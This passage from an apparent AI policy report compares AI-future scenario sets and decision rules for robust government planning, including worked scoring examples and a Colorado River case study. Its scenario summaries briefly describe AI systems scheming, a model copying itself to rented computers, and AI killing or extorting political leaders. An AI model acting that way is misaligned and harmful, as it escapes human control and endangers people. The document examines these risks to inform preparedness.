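| Scaling maximalist | Yes, with small improvements | Probably fast | Fast, because AI speeds up research | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s |
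| Paradigm shift advocate, nearer end | No, but targeted innovations could be | Uncertain | Gradual | AGI in the mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Paradigm shift advocate, sceptical end | No, AI needs a new approach | No specific view | Too early to ask | AGI in the 2050s or later |
| Economic sceptic | Possibly | Slowly | Possibly fast, but confined to laboratories | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

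The types help explain why two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same new model. A scaling maximalist may think the model only needs more computing power, while a sceptical paradigm shift advocate sees it as the latest product of a method that will eventually fail. An economic sceptic might agree with the maximalist about the model but expect most firms to take years to use it well.

These categories are less useful as labels for people. Two possible answers about current methods, two about the speed of adoption and three about takeoff make twelve combinations, far more than the table covers. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 but little economic change before 2045 would be both a scaling maximalist and an economic sceptic. *AI 2027* is also hard to classify. Sarma and colleagues treat it as the most detailed statement of the maximalist view, which they associate with a compressed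 takeoff, but they also describe it as potentially consistent with a gradual one.

### Disputes about safety and power

The three questions deal mainly with the timing of AI progress and its effects. Sarma and colleagues point to a separate RAND scheme that also considers how centralised ownership is and how large a role governance plays. To explain why the scenarios end differently, a planner also needs to ask how hard alignment is, how concentrated control becomes, and whether states cooperate.

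The sets differ widely on how long alignment would take. In the Centre for Future Generations' Licensed utopia, researchers learn to detect deception in October 2029 and announce a reliable way to stop AI from scheming six months later, with help from millions of automated researchers. The pause in *AI 2040* takes about five years, and Barnett and Scher's halt could last for decades. The six-month timeline may be too optimistic, because it relies on automated researchers that nobody yet knows how to align.

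If alignment is easy, a race need not end in extinction, and Barnett and Scher's halt loses much of its purpose. Misuse and war would remain dangerous, but the main worry might be the small group in control at the end of *AI 2027*'s slowdown story. If alignment is extremely hard, Licensed utopia becomes implausible, Tegmark's Benevolent dictator and Protector god are out of reach, and even the long pause in *AI 2040* might be too short.

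The scenarios disagree about how concentrated control becomes, which Özcan and colleagues also use to arrange CFG's scenarios. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's decision about Agent-4 matters so much because the company is well ahead of its American competitors. If several companies were level, the others would carry on even if OpenBrain shut Agent-4 down. The leading company's real lead has been smaller than OpenBrain's in the story, so this alternative deserves more attention.

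Concentrated control makes it easier to stop AI development, because fewer people have to agree, but it also makes tyranny easier. *AI 2040* accepts more competition by requiring companies to publish nearly all their research. If control stayed concentrated despite that rule, the end of its slowdown could look more like Tegmark's "Enslaved god" scenario, in which the outcome depends on who gives the AI its orders.

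Cooperation between states depends partly on whether they can check what their rivals are doing, which is possible in *AI 2040* but not in CFG's Arms race. If inspections like those in *AI 2040* work, a government in CFG's Arms race would have a much stronger reason to accept the pause, and Barnett and Scher's halt would be easier to enforce. If the inspections fail, Plan A's deal is likely to collapse into sabotage or a race.

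However, an agreement can fail even when cheating can be detected. In the Centre for Future Generations' Unstable pause, the American government openly announces a limited pilot of its restricted models, and China follows within days. Inspectors could have detected both projects and still not stopped them, because both governments had decided that the agreement was doing them too much harm.

### What experts thought went together in 2022

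Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed opinions on many of these factors. They divided the future into 14 dimensions, such as takeoff speed and international governance, each with three or four possible conditions. They counted 47 conditions, although their results table lists 46. Choosing one condition from each dimension gives more than 15 million combinations.

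Respondents rated how likely each condition was and how great its impact on security and stability would be. The researchers received 79 surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact. They approached AI companies, universities, organisations concerned with emerging risks, and online forums about AI alignment. Some respondents reported only basic knowledge, so this wasn't strictly a survey of experts, and those respondents' ratings varied much more than the others'. The table gives some of the average ratings, converted to a 100-point scale.

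| Condition | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 45 | 88 |
| Slow takeoff | 33 | 20 |
| Arms race | 67 | 86 |
| International cooperation | 37 | 13 |
| AI that seeks influence | 65 | 84 |
| Advanced AI in under 20 years | 42 | 78 |
| Advanced AI in 20 to 40 years | 66 | 59 |
| Advanced AI in over 40 years | 43 | 34 |

These ratings aren't probabilities, because the likelihoods for the three periods in which advanced AI might arrive add up to 151, and the three can't all be right. Their order still shows that respondents in 2022 favoured a date between about 2042 and 2062, later than every date for superintelligence in CFG's Take-off, *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*.

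Kilian and colleagues then used software to group conditions whose ratings were related. One group contained fast takeoff, an arms race, weak governance and advanced AI within 20 years. Another contained cooperation, strong governance and advanced AI more than 40 years away. The researchers also scored 1,120 pairs of conditions, sorted them into four clusters, and wrote a scenario for each, none of them built around international cooperation. Balancing Act has slow progress in a world of inward-looking nations. Accelerating Change has powerful corporate monopolies. In Shadow Intelligent Networks, advanced abilities emerge from many connected systems, and in Emergence, an arms race leads to a fast takeoff.

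Kilian and colleagues told respondents to judge every condition independently, then scored each pair by averaging the separate ratings, so the scores can't show whether cooperation and a fast takeoff are unlikely to occur together. Fast takeoff with cooperation gets a likelihood of 41, the average of 45 and 37, while fast takeoff with an arms race gets 56. Respondents didn't have to say how a fast takeoff would affect cooperation. It might make cooperation harder by giving governments less time to negotiate, or it might frighten them into an agreement. A survey could test this by asking people how likely cooperation would be if takeoff were fast, and again if it were slow.

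### Futures that few sets contain

Fast takeoff with good cooperation is also rare in the later sets. Britain's Government Office for Science gives the Take-Off scenario the highest score for capability and the lowest for cooperation. In *AI 2027*, the US and China are racing when AI research speeds up. Cooperation in *AI 2040* and in Barnett and Scher's halt is meant to prevent a fast takeoff. CFG's Licensed utopia comes closest to combining the two, but its treaty follows a frightening accident and keeps AI development within agreed limits. Tegmark's outcomes don't specify how fast takeoff was.

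This gap makes sense because governments that trust each other would probably use that trust to slow down, but they might not succeed. Suppose the countries in *AI 2040* had their deal, and a researcher then found a way to train AI with a hundredth of the computing power. Any country still hiding 1% of its AI computing power could then do with that 1% what had previously taken all of it. Governments would face a fast takeoff despite cooperating well, and they would need to have agreed beforehand on who could order an emergency shutdown. The Centre for Future Generations doesn't test for such a shock in its nine core factors. It considered a jump from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in under a month, but left it out because it thought the main effect would be a greater chance of misalignment.

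Another neglected future is one in which AI is very capable and businesses are free to use it, but most don't. The British set has no such scenario. Adoption scores 4 or 5 wherever capability scores at least 3, because the Government Office for Science generally assumes that better AI will attract more users, though it acknowledges that law, culture or restricted access could keep adoption low. In CFG's Unstable pause, few people can use the best AI, but because governments restrict it. A treasury that tested its budget only against these futures could miss the economic sceptic's case, in which AI companies spend enormous sums and the expected tax revenue arrives ten years late.

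Few scenario sets consider China developing transformative AI first. The US leads in Britain's Take-Off and in *AI 2027*, and in CFG's Arms race China catches up by stealing American models, then falls behind again. The older survey covers this possibility better, with the Emergence scenario by Kilian and colleagues placing a fast, secretive takeoff in a non-Western state. The difference could be severe for Britain or the EU, because a plan that relies on an alliance with the US for early access to the best models would be of little use if China had them.

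## What makes a plan robust across many futures?

A government can't prepare separately for every future in these sets, so it has to compare plans without knowing which future it will face. A robust plan does acceptably well in many futures, even if it is the best in none. Planners still have to decide what counts as acceptable, how many futures are enough, and whether likely futures should count for more than unlikely ones. Decision theorists have several rules for this, and different rules can lead to different plans.

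### Four decision rules

In the formulas below, u(a, s) is the score of plan a in branch s, where higher is better, and p(s) is the probability of branch s.

| Rule | What to calculate for each plan | Choose the plan with |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | The sum over all branches of p(s) × u(a, s) | The highest result |
| Best worst case | The minimum of u(a, s) over all branches | The highest result |
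| Smallest maximum regret | The maximum over all branches of best(s) − u(a, s), where best(s) is the top score any plan gets in branch s | The lowest result |
| Most acceptable branches | The number of branches in which u(a, s) ≥ t, where t is the lowest acceptable score | The highest result |

Only the first rule uses probabilities. The second compares plans by their lowest scores, even if those come from branches where no plan could have done well. The third allows for this by using regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a branch than the best plan for that branch. A plan that scores 10 in a branch where the best plan scores 12 has a regret of only 2.

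The fourth rule is a simple form of what Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, call robust satisficing. "Satisficing" means settling for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A robust satisficer decides what outcome would be good enough, then picks the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances.

### A worked example

Suppose a government can put its money and political attention into one of three plans. It can wait for clearer evidence, work first on a treaty that limits dangerous AI, or build response capacity, meaning the staff, legal powers and tools to detect and contain AI emergencies. The scores below, which run from 0 to 100, are invented only to show how the rules work.

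| Plan | Slow progress | Fast and cooperative | Fast race | Fast and concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 90 | 60 | 5 | 10 |
| Treaty first | 45 | 100 | 55 | 20 |
| Response capacity | 65 | 70 | 45 | 35 |

Waiting does well if progress is slow, because the government saves money and leaves useful technology alone. In a race, waiting does badly because the evidence becomes clear too late to act on. The treaty does best when other countries want one, and badly when a single developer is so far ahead that it has little reason to accept limits. Response capacity is useful in every branch but ranks first only in the concentrated one.

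| Plan | Average with equal weights | Worst case | Maximum regret | Branches scoring at least 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 41.25 | 5 | 50 | 2 |
| Treaty first | 55 | 20 | 45 | 3 |
| Response capacity | 53.75 | 35 | 30 | 4 |

The treaty has the highest average, but response capacity ranks first under the other three rules. Response capacity's regrets in the four branches are 25, 30, 10 and 0, so its maximum regret is 30. The treaty's maximum regret is 45, in the slow progress branch, where it scores 45 and waiting would have scored 90.

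The last column depends heavily on the threshold. If the government required a score of 40, the treaty and response capacity would tie at three branches each. At 50, all three plans would pass in two branches. At 80, response capacity would come last because it never scores that high. A planner who already favours one plan could choose a threshold to suit it, so officials should agree on the threshold before they see the scores.

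Each plan's average depends on how likely each branch is. Let p be the chance of slow progress, and split the rest equally among the three fast branches. Waiting averages 25 across those branches, so its expected value is 90p + 25(1 − p), or 25 + 65p. The same calculation gives about 58.3 − 13.3p for the treaty and 50 + 15p for response capacity. The treaty has the highest expected value when p is below about 0.29, response capacity when p is between 0.29 and 0.5, and waiting when p is above 0.5.

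This is often more useful than a single answer. An official who puts the chance of slow progress at 35% and a colleague who puts it at 45% can both support response capacity without settling their disagreement. They would need a better forecast only if one of them thought the chance was below 29% or above 50%.

The calculation also shows how many points a government would lose by choosing the wrong plan. If fast progress were certain, building response capacity would be expected to score about 8 points less than a treaty. If slow progress were certain, it would score 25 points less than waiting, and a treaty would score 45 points less than waiting.

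The treaty's narrow lead depends not only on the speed of AI progress but also on how likely other countries are to cooperate, because it assumes that the fast branches are equally likely. If each branch starts with a 25% chance, moving seven percentage points from the cooperative branch to the race would give response capacity the highest expected value.

### Starting with the plan

Real decisions can involve thousands of futures, and planners can improve plans as well as rank them. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, developed a method for this at RAND called Robust Decision Making. Planners start with a proposed plan and look for futures in which it fails. Lempert (2020) describes this as doing the analysis "backwards", because conventional analysts predict the future first and then look for the best response.

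Participants first agree on the possible actions, the uncertainties outside their control, the measures of success, and how these might affect one another. A computer then runs each plan through hundreds to millions of futures. Analysts look for the conditions in which a plan does badly, work out what it would cost to protect against them, and revise the plan. Then they test the new version for weaknesses.

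In the worked example, the treaty does poorly in the futures with slow progress or concentrated control. The government could add a power to inspect the leading developer and make the treaty's limits apply only once AI reaches an agreed level of ability. If the revised treaty scored 65, 85, 50 and 40, its average would be 60, its worst case 40 and its maximum regret 25, which would beat all three original plans on each measure. These scores are invented, so a real revision would have to be tested in the same simulation as the other plans.

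The method uses computers because people are poor at following long chains of consequences. Lempert and colleagues cite research finding that people's mental simulations usually have no more than three key variables and six steps. People are still needed to suggest plans, notice patterns and say which outcomes they care about. Participants who disagree about what counts as success can judge the same futures by different measures and look for a plan that does reasonably well by all of them.

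Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. They found that no fixed strategy was robust, whether it kept to the present course or made a crash effort to reduce environmental damage. Strategies that could change did better, including one they called Safety Valve. They then had the computer search for the future in which Safety Valve did worst. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) explains that a safety valve in climate policy would ensure that emissions fall without the cuts becoming too expensive.

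### Finding what the failures have in common

Knowing that a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 futures doesn't help much unless we also know what those futures have in common. In *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, Groves and Lempert (2007) ran many simulations of California water management and used statistics to find the cases that mattered most for the decision, a technique now called scenario discovery.

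The computer searches for a short description that fits many of the failures and few of the successes. For example, suppose a treaty fails in 200 of the 1,000 futures, and 150 of those failures are among the 180 futures with a takeoff shorter than a year and a leading developer at least nine months ahead. Those two conditions cover 75% of the failures, and the treaty fails in 83% of the futures that meet them. Adding a third condition might raise the 83%, but it would usually lower the 75% by leaving some failures out. Planners want both percentages to be high and the description to be short enough for a minister to remember.

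The Centre for Future Generations wrote its scenarios before there was a particular plan to test. Scenario discovery starts with a plan, so a different plan can produce different scenarios. The search may also find slow failures that writers would miss. Lempert and colleagues note that people prefer stories about one dramatic event to stories about small changes that add up, so a hand-picked set of scenarios may neglect something like gradual disempowerment.

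### Four hundred futures for the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people in the United States and Mexico. The rules for running its two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026, and the seven American states that share the river have not agreed on long-term replacements. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) compares several options across 400 futures with different river flows.

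The bureau, which runs the dams, had practical reasons to stop relying on probabilities. It had funded research into better predictions since 2004, but the predictions improved only a little. It also concluded that earlier risk estimates had failed to convey the real danger and had contributed to poor protection against the drought that began in 2000.

One goal is to keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet. If the surface falls ten feet below that, Glen Canyon Dam can't generate electricity and may not be able to deliver water reliably. The table shows the share of futures in which each option keeps each lake above its target level from 2027 to 2039. If the river's average flow over the ten years from 2027 is at or below the figure in the last column, Lake Powell would probably miss its target at least once. Flow is in millions of acre-feet a year, and an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres.

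| Option | Lake Powell stays above 3,500 feet | Lake Mead stays above 975 feet | Flow at which Lake Powell probably fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 4% | 32% | 19.6 |
| Basic Coordination | 19% | 62% | 11.9 |
| Supply Driven, with cuts shared in proportion | 35% | 81% | 12.5 |
| The bureau's preferred option | 58% | 72% | 10.1 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 81% | 74% | 9.3 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 94% | 77% | 8.1 |

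The last column lets people compare a plan's breaking point with the river's past flows. Flow averaged 11.8 over the driest ten years on record, and the preferred option would probably fail at Lake Powell only if the ten-year average fell about 15% below that. This is somewhat reassuring, but the Bureau of Reclamation also estimated that the ten years ending in 2026 would set a new record low of about 11.5.

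No option is best for both lakes. Supply Driven does best for Lake Mead but poorly for Lake Powell. For Lake Powell, it succeeds in more futures than Basic Coordination but has a worse breaking point, so how the two compare depends on the measure. The two measures cover slightly different periods, and a ten-year average can hide several very dry years in a row. Planners should therefore check both measures before calling one plan more robust than another.

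Maximum Operational Flexibility protects Lake Powell best, but it allows annual water deliveries to be cut by up to 4 million acre-feet, compared with 0.6 million under No Action. The bureau preferred an option that protects Lake Powell less but also cuts deliveries less. Someone would have had to decide how much a fuller reservoir is worth to a farmer who loses water before using any of the four decision rules to make that choice.

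The bureau also found conditions in which every option performed poorly. If the river averaged less than 10 million acre-feet a year, Lake Mead would be below 975 feet in 49% of months under the preferred option, 56% under Maximum Operational Flexibility and 59% under Enhanced Coordination, even though all three rely on large cuts in deliveries. Officials worried about such a dry future need to consider measures beyond new reservoir rules.

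AI planners can't directly copy this analysis. The bureau has more than a century of flow records and a model of how water moves through the reservoirs, but nobody has a comparable model of how a treaty would affect an AI race. Planners could score each policy in each of CFG's 210 remaining combinations, but most of those scores would be personal judgements. A computer search for patterns in the scores would mainly reveal the judges' opinions. It could still expose inconsistencies, but it would provide much weaker evidence than the river study.

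### Do these methods avoid probabilities?

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether robust satisficing seems sensible only because people are implicitly relying on probabilities. Someone who concludes that a plan will probably succeed because it succeeds in 94% of futures is assuming that the futures are about equally likely, or that the ones where it succeeds are likelier than the rest.

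The selection of futures can therefore have the same effect as assigning probabilities. The 400 futures described in the Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) include recent flows in different sequences, climate projections and a severe sixteenth-century drought. For one group, the bureau began with 5,600 simulated futures and removed 996 very wet ones, because it doubted that such high flows were plausible and didn't want them to make the whole set wetter. From the rest, it chose 150 that differed as much as possible from one another and from the futures it already had.

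These choices may be good for finding weaknesses, but they mean the preferred option's 58% is not a 58% chance of success. If the bureau had kept the wet futures, most options would probably have looked better at protecting the reservoirs. Even so, Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* (2026) reports that some critics thought the draft's flow estimates did not allow for enough scarcity.

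Giving every branch equal weight has the same problem, because the result depends on how planners divide up the future. In the worked example, suppose they split slow progress into two branches, one in which AI stalls and one in which it improves gradually, with the same scores in both. Slow progress would then make up two of the five branches, as in the British set. Its weight would rise from 25% to 40%, and response capacity would overtake the treaty without any new evidence about AI.

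Real sets of scenarios can be much more lopsided. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) report that twelve of the fifteen scenarios America's emergency agency used for national planning were about terrorism. They rate government capabilities against AI scenarios without weighting the scenarios.

The best reply is to try many sets of probabilities and see which conclusions still hold. Lempert and colleagues recommend asking how different the assumed probabilities would have to be to change the decision. Some conclusions hardly depend on the probabilities. For example, Maximum Operational Flexibility keeps Lake Powell above its target at much lower flows than No Action, so it protects that lake better under almost any view of the river's future. The choice between the treaty and response capacity is much more sensitive to the probabilities,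 and planners should report that difference in sensitivity.

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should settle for "good enough" when they could look for the best plan and count robustness as one of its merits. Suppose an improved version of response capacity scored ten points more in every branch. Both versions would score at least 35 in all four branches, so the fourth rule would treat them as equal, although the improved one is better. Planners can break ties by average score, but then they again have to decide how to weight the branches.

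Mogensen and Thorstad look to voting theory for a possible justification for counting the branches in which a plan is acceptable. The method resembles an election in which voters can approve as many candidates as they like, with branches as the voters and plans as the candidates. The comparison is most convincing when the branches represent real people with different expectations or values. It is less convincing when they are just combinations on a planner's list, because the planner can add voters by splitting a branch.

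The philosophical objection matters less if Robust Decision Making is a practical procedure. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, considers whether such methods define what makes a decision right or are heuristics, practical procedures that help institutions decide well. A ministry can learn a great deal by searching for the conditions in which its plan fails, without believing that the most robust plan is always the right one.

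Robustness also suits some people better than others. Lempert and colleagues point out that entrepreneurs, or leaders unhappy with the status quo, may care most about a few futures with huge gains. In AI policy, someone who thinks extinction is likely on the present course has a similar reason to reject a plan that is moderately useful everywhere. Barnett and Scher, for example, might prefer an international halt with a small chance of success over response capacity that would work in most small emergencies but fail in one that threatens extinction.

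### When one branch decides everything

A single far-fetched branch can change which plan is best under the worst-case rule. Suppose there is a fifth branch in which foreign agents take over the new response agency and use its emergency powers against the public. Response capacity scores 0 there, and the other two plans score 25. The treaty now has the best worst case, however unlikely the takeover is.

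That branch wouldn't change the choice under the regret rule, because response capacity's regret in it is 25 and its maximum regret is still 30. But other unlikely branches could change it. If a treaty scored 100 in the new branch and the other plans scored 50, response capacity's maximum regret would rise to 50, and the choice would shift to the treaty, whose maximum regret would be 45.

Adding a plan can also change the regret ranking, even if the government would reject that plan. Suppose the government considers a national project to build powerful AI first, which scores 100 in a race but no more than 20 in the other branches. Its maximum regret is at least 80, so a government using the rule would reject it. But it raises the best score in the race from 55 to 100, which increases response capacity's regret there from 10 to 55. The treaty's maximum regret stays at 45, so the treaty now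 ranks first.

These rules also cause problems in groups. Lempert and colleagues list several faults that the statistician Leonard Savage found in the minimax regret rule. The rule can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters. It can also give one person's extreme view as much weight as a view that everyone else shares, so people may exaggerate their beliefs to get the result they want.

Removing every unlikely future would be a mistake too. Lempert and colleagues advise including doubtful futures at first, because leaving out one that matters is usually the more serious error. If a doubtful future turns out to decide the result, analysts should examine it and drop it if it proves implausible. This is sensible, but a department that dislikes the result has a reason to call the future implausible. It should publish the results with and without the disputed future, so that others can see how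 much depends on it.

### Extinction and permanent loss of control

No ordinary scoring scale represents extinction well. If extinction scores 0, then waiting in the fast race, which scores 5, is rated almost as bad. The scale also treats the gap between 0 and 5 as equal to the gap between 90 and 95, although the first might be the difference between extinction and a terrible but temporary crisis.

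Giving extinction an enormous negative score creates a different problem, because the decision would depend on tiny differences in probability that nobody can estimate reliably. If extinction scores minus one million, a plan that lowers its probability by one in ten thousand gains 100 points, as much as the whole original scale.

The other rules have problems too. Suppose that in one branch AI kills everyone whichever plan the government chooses. All three plans then have a worst case of 0, so the worst-case rule ranks them equally. The regret rule works better here, because every plan has zero regret in that branch and the comparison depends on branches where the choice matters. But Savage proposed this rule for cases in which people are sure that at least one option keeps the largest loss acceptably small, and they can't be sure of that when every plan leaves some avoidable chance of extinction.

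One solution is to score survival separately, much as the bureau reports reservoir levels separately from cuts in deliveries. Planners would first identify the conditions in which each plan could allow extinction or permanent loss of control, and only then compare costs, jobs and growth. This makes the danger visible, but it doesn't settle how much to give up for a small gain in safety. If survival always came first, even a tiny reduction in risk could justify a worldwide surveillance state like the one in Tegmark's 1984 scenario, which might itself be a permanent disaster.

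Planners also need to choose how far ahead to look. Convergence Analysis points out that a steady 1% chance of existential catastrophe each year adds up to about 63% over a century. Over ten years the total is less than 10%, so a plan that holds the risk at 1% a year might look acceptable when judged over ten years. A better plan would keep reducing the annual risk. Convergence Analysis also warns against looking only at risks from AI, because AI might help people survive other dangers.

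### Robustness and flexibility

Robustness is how well a plan does across different futures, while flexibility is how easily people can change it. A high sea wall is robust against many storms but hard to move. A hired pump is flexible but may be too small for the first big flood.

A plan that officials can adjust as events unfold can do better across many futures than one that fixes every action at the start. For example, the bureau's preferred option sets limits for ten years and lets officials write new operating rules within them about every two years.

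But flexibility is useful only if people can recognise what is happening and act in time. In the worked example, waiting scores 5 in the fast race, even though it looks like the most flexible plan because it commits the government to nothing. Inspectors take years to train and treaties take years to negotiate, so by the time the government knows it needs them, it may be too late to get them.

Flexibility can also weaken an agreement. A government might want the right to leave an AI treaty at a month's notice in case its rivals cheat. That right would give the rivals less reason to rely on the treaty and more reason to prepare secretly for its collapse.

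## Which preparations hold up across many AI futures?

Most advice about preparing for AI rests on argument alone. One exception is an August 2026 pilot study in which Mengesha and colleagues rated government capabilities against a library of AI emergencies. The study is too small to base a budget on, but we can compare the advice with its ratings.

A no-regret preparation is a step that helps, or at least does no serious harm, whichever future occurs. A contingent preparation is worth taking only if a particular future occurs. Some of the most disputed proposals fit neither category because they help in one future and do damage in another.

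### Rating what a government can do

Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's list from 2008 to 2020, but the country's plans didn't anticipate a virus like the one that causes Covid-19, which people can spread without symptoms. Mengesha and colleagues start instead with what a government would need to be able to do. If an unreleased AI model copied itself to rented computers tomorrow, who would notice? Which agency would take charge, and could it legally make the owner switch off the machines? Officials can answer these questions without agreeing on how likely such an escape is.

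The researchers collected scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-related biological threats and AI-related cyberattacks. They sorted the scenarios in each class by three yes-or-no features. For cyberattacks, these were whether somebody intended the harm, whether few or many people had the AI capability, and whether the AI acted without human approval. Three features give eight combinations per class, or 32 in all, but the library has 28 scenarios (one chart counts 29). When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the researchers kept the most severe one.

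They then listed 65 capabilities, each an action applied to a target, such as cutting off a deployed AI model. They had time to rate only 13, asking five questions about each one for every scenario.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Does the scenario create a need for it? | Yes or no |
| Could a competent government improvise it in time? | Yes or no |
| Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
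| How effective is it? | 1 (no noticeable effect) to 3 (changes the course of the crisis) |
| How bad are its side effects? | 1 (costs only money and effort) to 3 (does lasting harm, or harms people who faced little of the risk) |

Five decision rules turn the answers into priorities. Under each rule, a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it passes.

| Rule | A capability passes in a scenario if |
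|---|---|
| No-regret | The scenario creates a need for it, its effectiveness is at least 2, and its side effects are at most 2 |
| Decisive only | Its effectiveness is 3 and its side effects are at most 2 |
| Do no harm | Its effectiveness is at least 2 and it costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | Its effectiveness is at least 2 and the response would fail without it |
| Worst case | It passes the load-bearing rule in a scenario that threatens human existence |

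Institutional mobilisation (getting the responsible bodies organised and working) and joint action with other countries both ranked at or near the top under most rules. If a larger study found the same, a government could start on both before its ministers decided how much risk to accept.

The "decisive only" rule gave a very different ranking. Institutional mobilisation fell to 0.04, or one of the library's 28 scenarios, while containing a deployed model rose to 0.32, or nine scenarios, the highest score under that rule. Coordination was useful in almost every scenario, but it hardly ever ended a crisis by itself. Cutting off a model could stop the chain of events, though it was useful in fewer scenarios.

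Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, while the biological scenarios needed far fewer. In those loss-of-control scenarios, the response would fail if any one of the 12 were missing or didn't work. If a government had all 12, and each had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be 0.9¹², or about 28%.

This result makes the rankings harder to use, because they score each capability separately. A government that bought only the two top-ranked capabilities would still fail in a scenario that needs 12. It would do better to choose a few emergencies and put together everything each one requires, even if some items score poorly in the rest of the library.

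Improvising is also harder for some threats than for others. Mengesha and colleagues compared what the scenarios required with what a government could improvise. They put the gap at 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological threats (38%) and cyberattacks (36%), where governments already have agencies and procedures to build on.

Preparing for the very worst cases added only four capabilities, all for containing computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. The other nine of the 13 capabilities were already useful in global catastrophes short of extinction. However, only seven scenarios counted as existential, and the researchers had not yet rated the severity of the cyberattacks.

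### How much weight can the pilot bear?

Rating all 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios would mean judging 1,820 pairs. The pilot covered 13 capabilities, or at most 364 pairs, so any of the 52 unrated capabilities might have ranked first. The researchers did the rating themselves, and at most two of them rated each capability.

The choice of scenarios in the library also gives hidden weight to some preparations, much as the older American planning scenarios favoured defences against terrorism. The library is weighted towards severe emergencies because the researchers preferred the severe version of each. It is also weighted towards powerful AI. Every scenario fits at least two of Britain's five futures, but most do not fit one of them, Slow Burn.

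A capability can score well under the "no-regret" rule and still do severe harm in some scenarios, because the rule counts only the scenarios where it helps. Suppose one capability helps in 25 of 28 scenarios and does severe harm in the other three, while another helps in 20 and never does harm. The first scores 0.89 and the second 0.71, so the harmful one ranks higher. Officials would need to check separately for scenarios where a capability does harm.

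Price hardly affects the scores either. A list of emergency telephone numbers and a billion-pound monitoring system can both get the best mark for side effects, because neither has a downside beyond the money and effort it takes. The ratings also assume that the government acts in good faith, which is a large assumption in the class about concentration of power, where the government may be the source of the danger.

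The researchers' most practical suggestions hold up against these objections because they require so little. One is to name a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis. Another is to check which contacts already exist with AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators. Officials built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and Covid, but it would have been much better to have them beforehand.

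### What other institutions recommend

Sarma and colleagues divide policies by whether they depend on when transformative AI arrives. They argue that whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, a government needs technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track their progress, and forums for international coordination. Among the policies that do depend on timing, strict near-term safety requirements make sense if AGI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it is far away.

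The overlap with the pilot is clearest for international coordination, which is supported by both an argument and a few ratings. Expertise and evaluation are supported only by an argument, though it is a good one, since a government that can't judge what an AI system does will struggle to regulate it, buy it or respond when it fails. Sarma and colleagues did not score their list against a set of scenarios.

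The common claim that preparing too early does much less harm than preparing too late holds better for spending on evaluators than for regulation. Early spending on evaluators would still produce useful staff if AGI came in 2050. Early regulation could do more harm, because it might favour large companies that can afford to comply, discourage open research, or hold back AI tools for defence. Those losses are hard to count, since nobody can list the inventions that researchers never attempted. Taken far enough, the claim could justify any amount of spending on precautions.

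Even the four robust investments depend partly on timing. If AGI arrives before 2030, as some company leaders expect, many of these institutions would not be ready. Sarma and colleagues therefore prioritize whatever a government can do quickly.

Sorting policies only by timeline also hides other ways they can fail, such as when alignment is hard. Sarma and colleagues recommend steady support for American AI research, computing infrastructure and talent on any timeline. That would help the United States if progress is gradual and AI is easy to control. But in a race like the one in *AI 2027*, faster domestic research could shorten the time available to make AI safe.

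In *The closing window for AI governance*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) draws lessons from its ten endings. The think tank calls for more technical experts throughout government, faster policymaking, and better foresight that combines scenarios with specific numbers. It also recommends building resilience, through defences and institutions that can adapt to new threats, rather than relying only on controls over who can use AI. The EU's AI Act is some evidence that policymaking needs to be faster, since it took more than three years to pass while the technology kept changing.

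CFG does not check whether these measures would have changed any of its endings. Its scenarios suggest that the effect would vary. In Decentralised mayhem, a government that could adopt new rules within weeks might contain the damage from an unsafe open model. In Loss of control, AI systems kill or extort political leaders, whose governments then rush to build robots. Fast policymaking would help the AI there, because fewer officials and courts could slow it down.

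Britain's Government Office for Science lists seven themes that recur across most or all of its futures, including rising capabilities, uneven adoption and continued global competition. It says these are not policy prescriptions. Some themes recur because they were built into the scenarios. Capabilities, for example, rise in every scenario because the scoring scale only allows increases. Another theme, a highly concentrated market for the best AI, doesn't hold in the Open Frontier scenario, where many companies and countries compete at the top.

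The British scenarios indirectly support one preparation, better cyber defence. In all five, AI helps criminals or hostile states attack computer systems, though the damage varies. In Slow Burn, defenders mostly keep up, while in Open Frontier they fall behind and attacks on essential infrastructure are frequent. Better defence would be useful in every scenario, but least useful in Take-Off if the defences ran on the misaligned leading system.

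### Publishing AI research or securing it

Plan A, the slowdown that *AI 2040* recommends, requires companies to publish nearly all their research. *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares that policy with three alternatives and estimates what fraction of new methods would leak under each.

| Option | Who sees the research | Estimated leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost anyone | 67% |
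| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors at a guarded site, with edited reports for outsiders | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Only people who stay inside a sealed site and cannot send information out | 14% |
| A ban on large-scale AI research | Nobody, because companies develop no new methods there | Not applicable |

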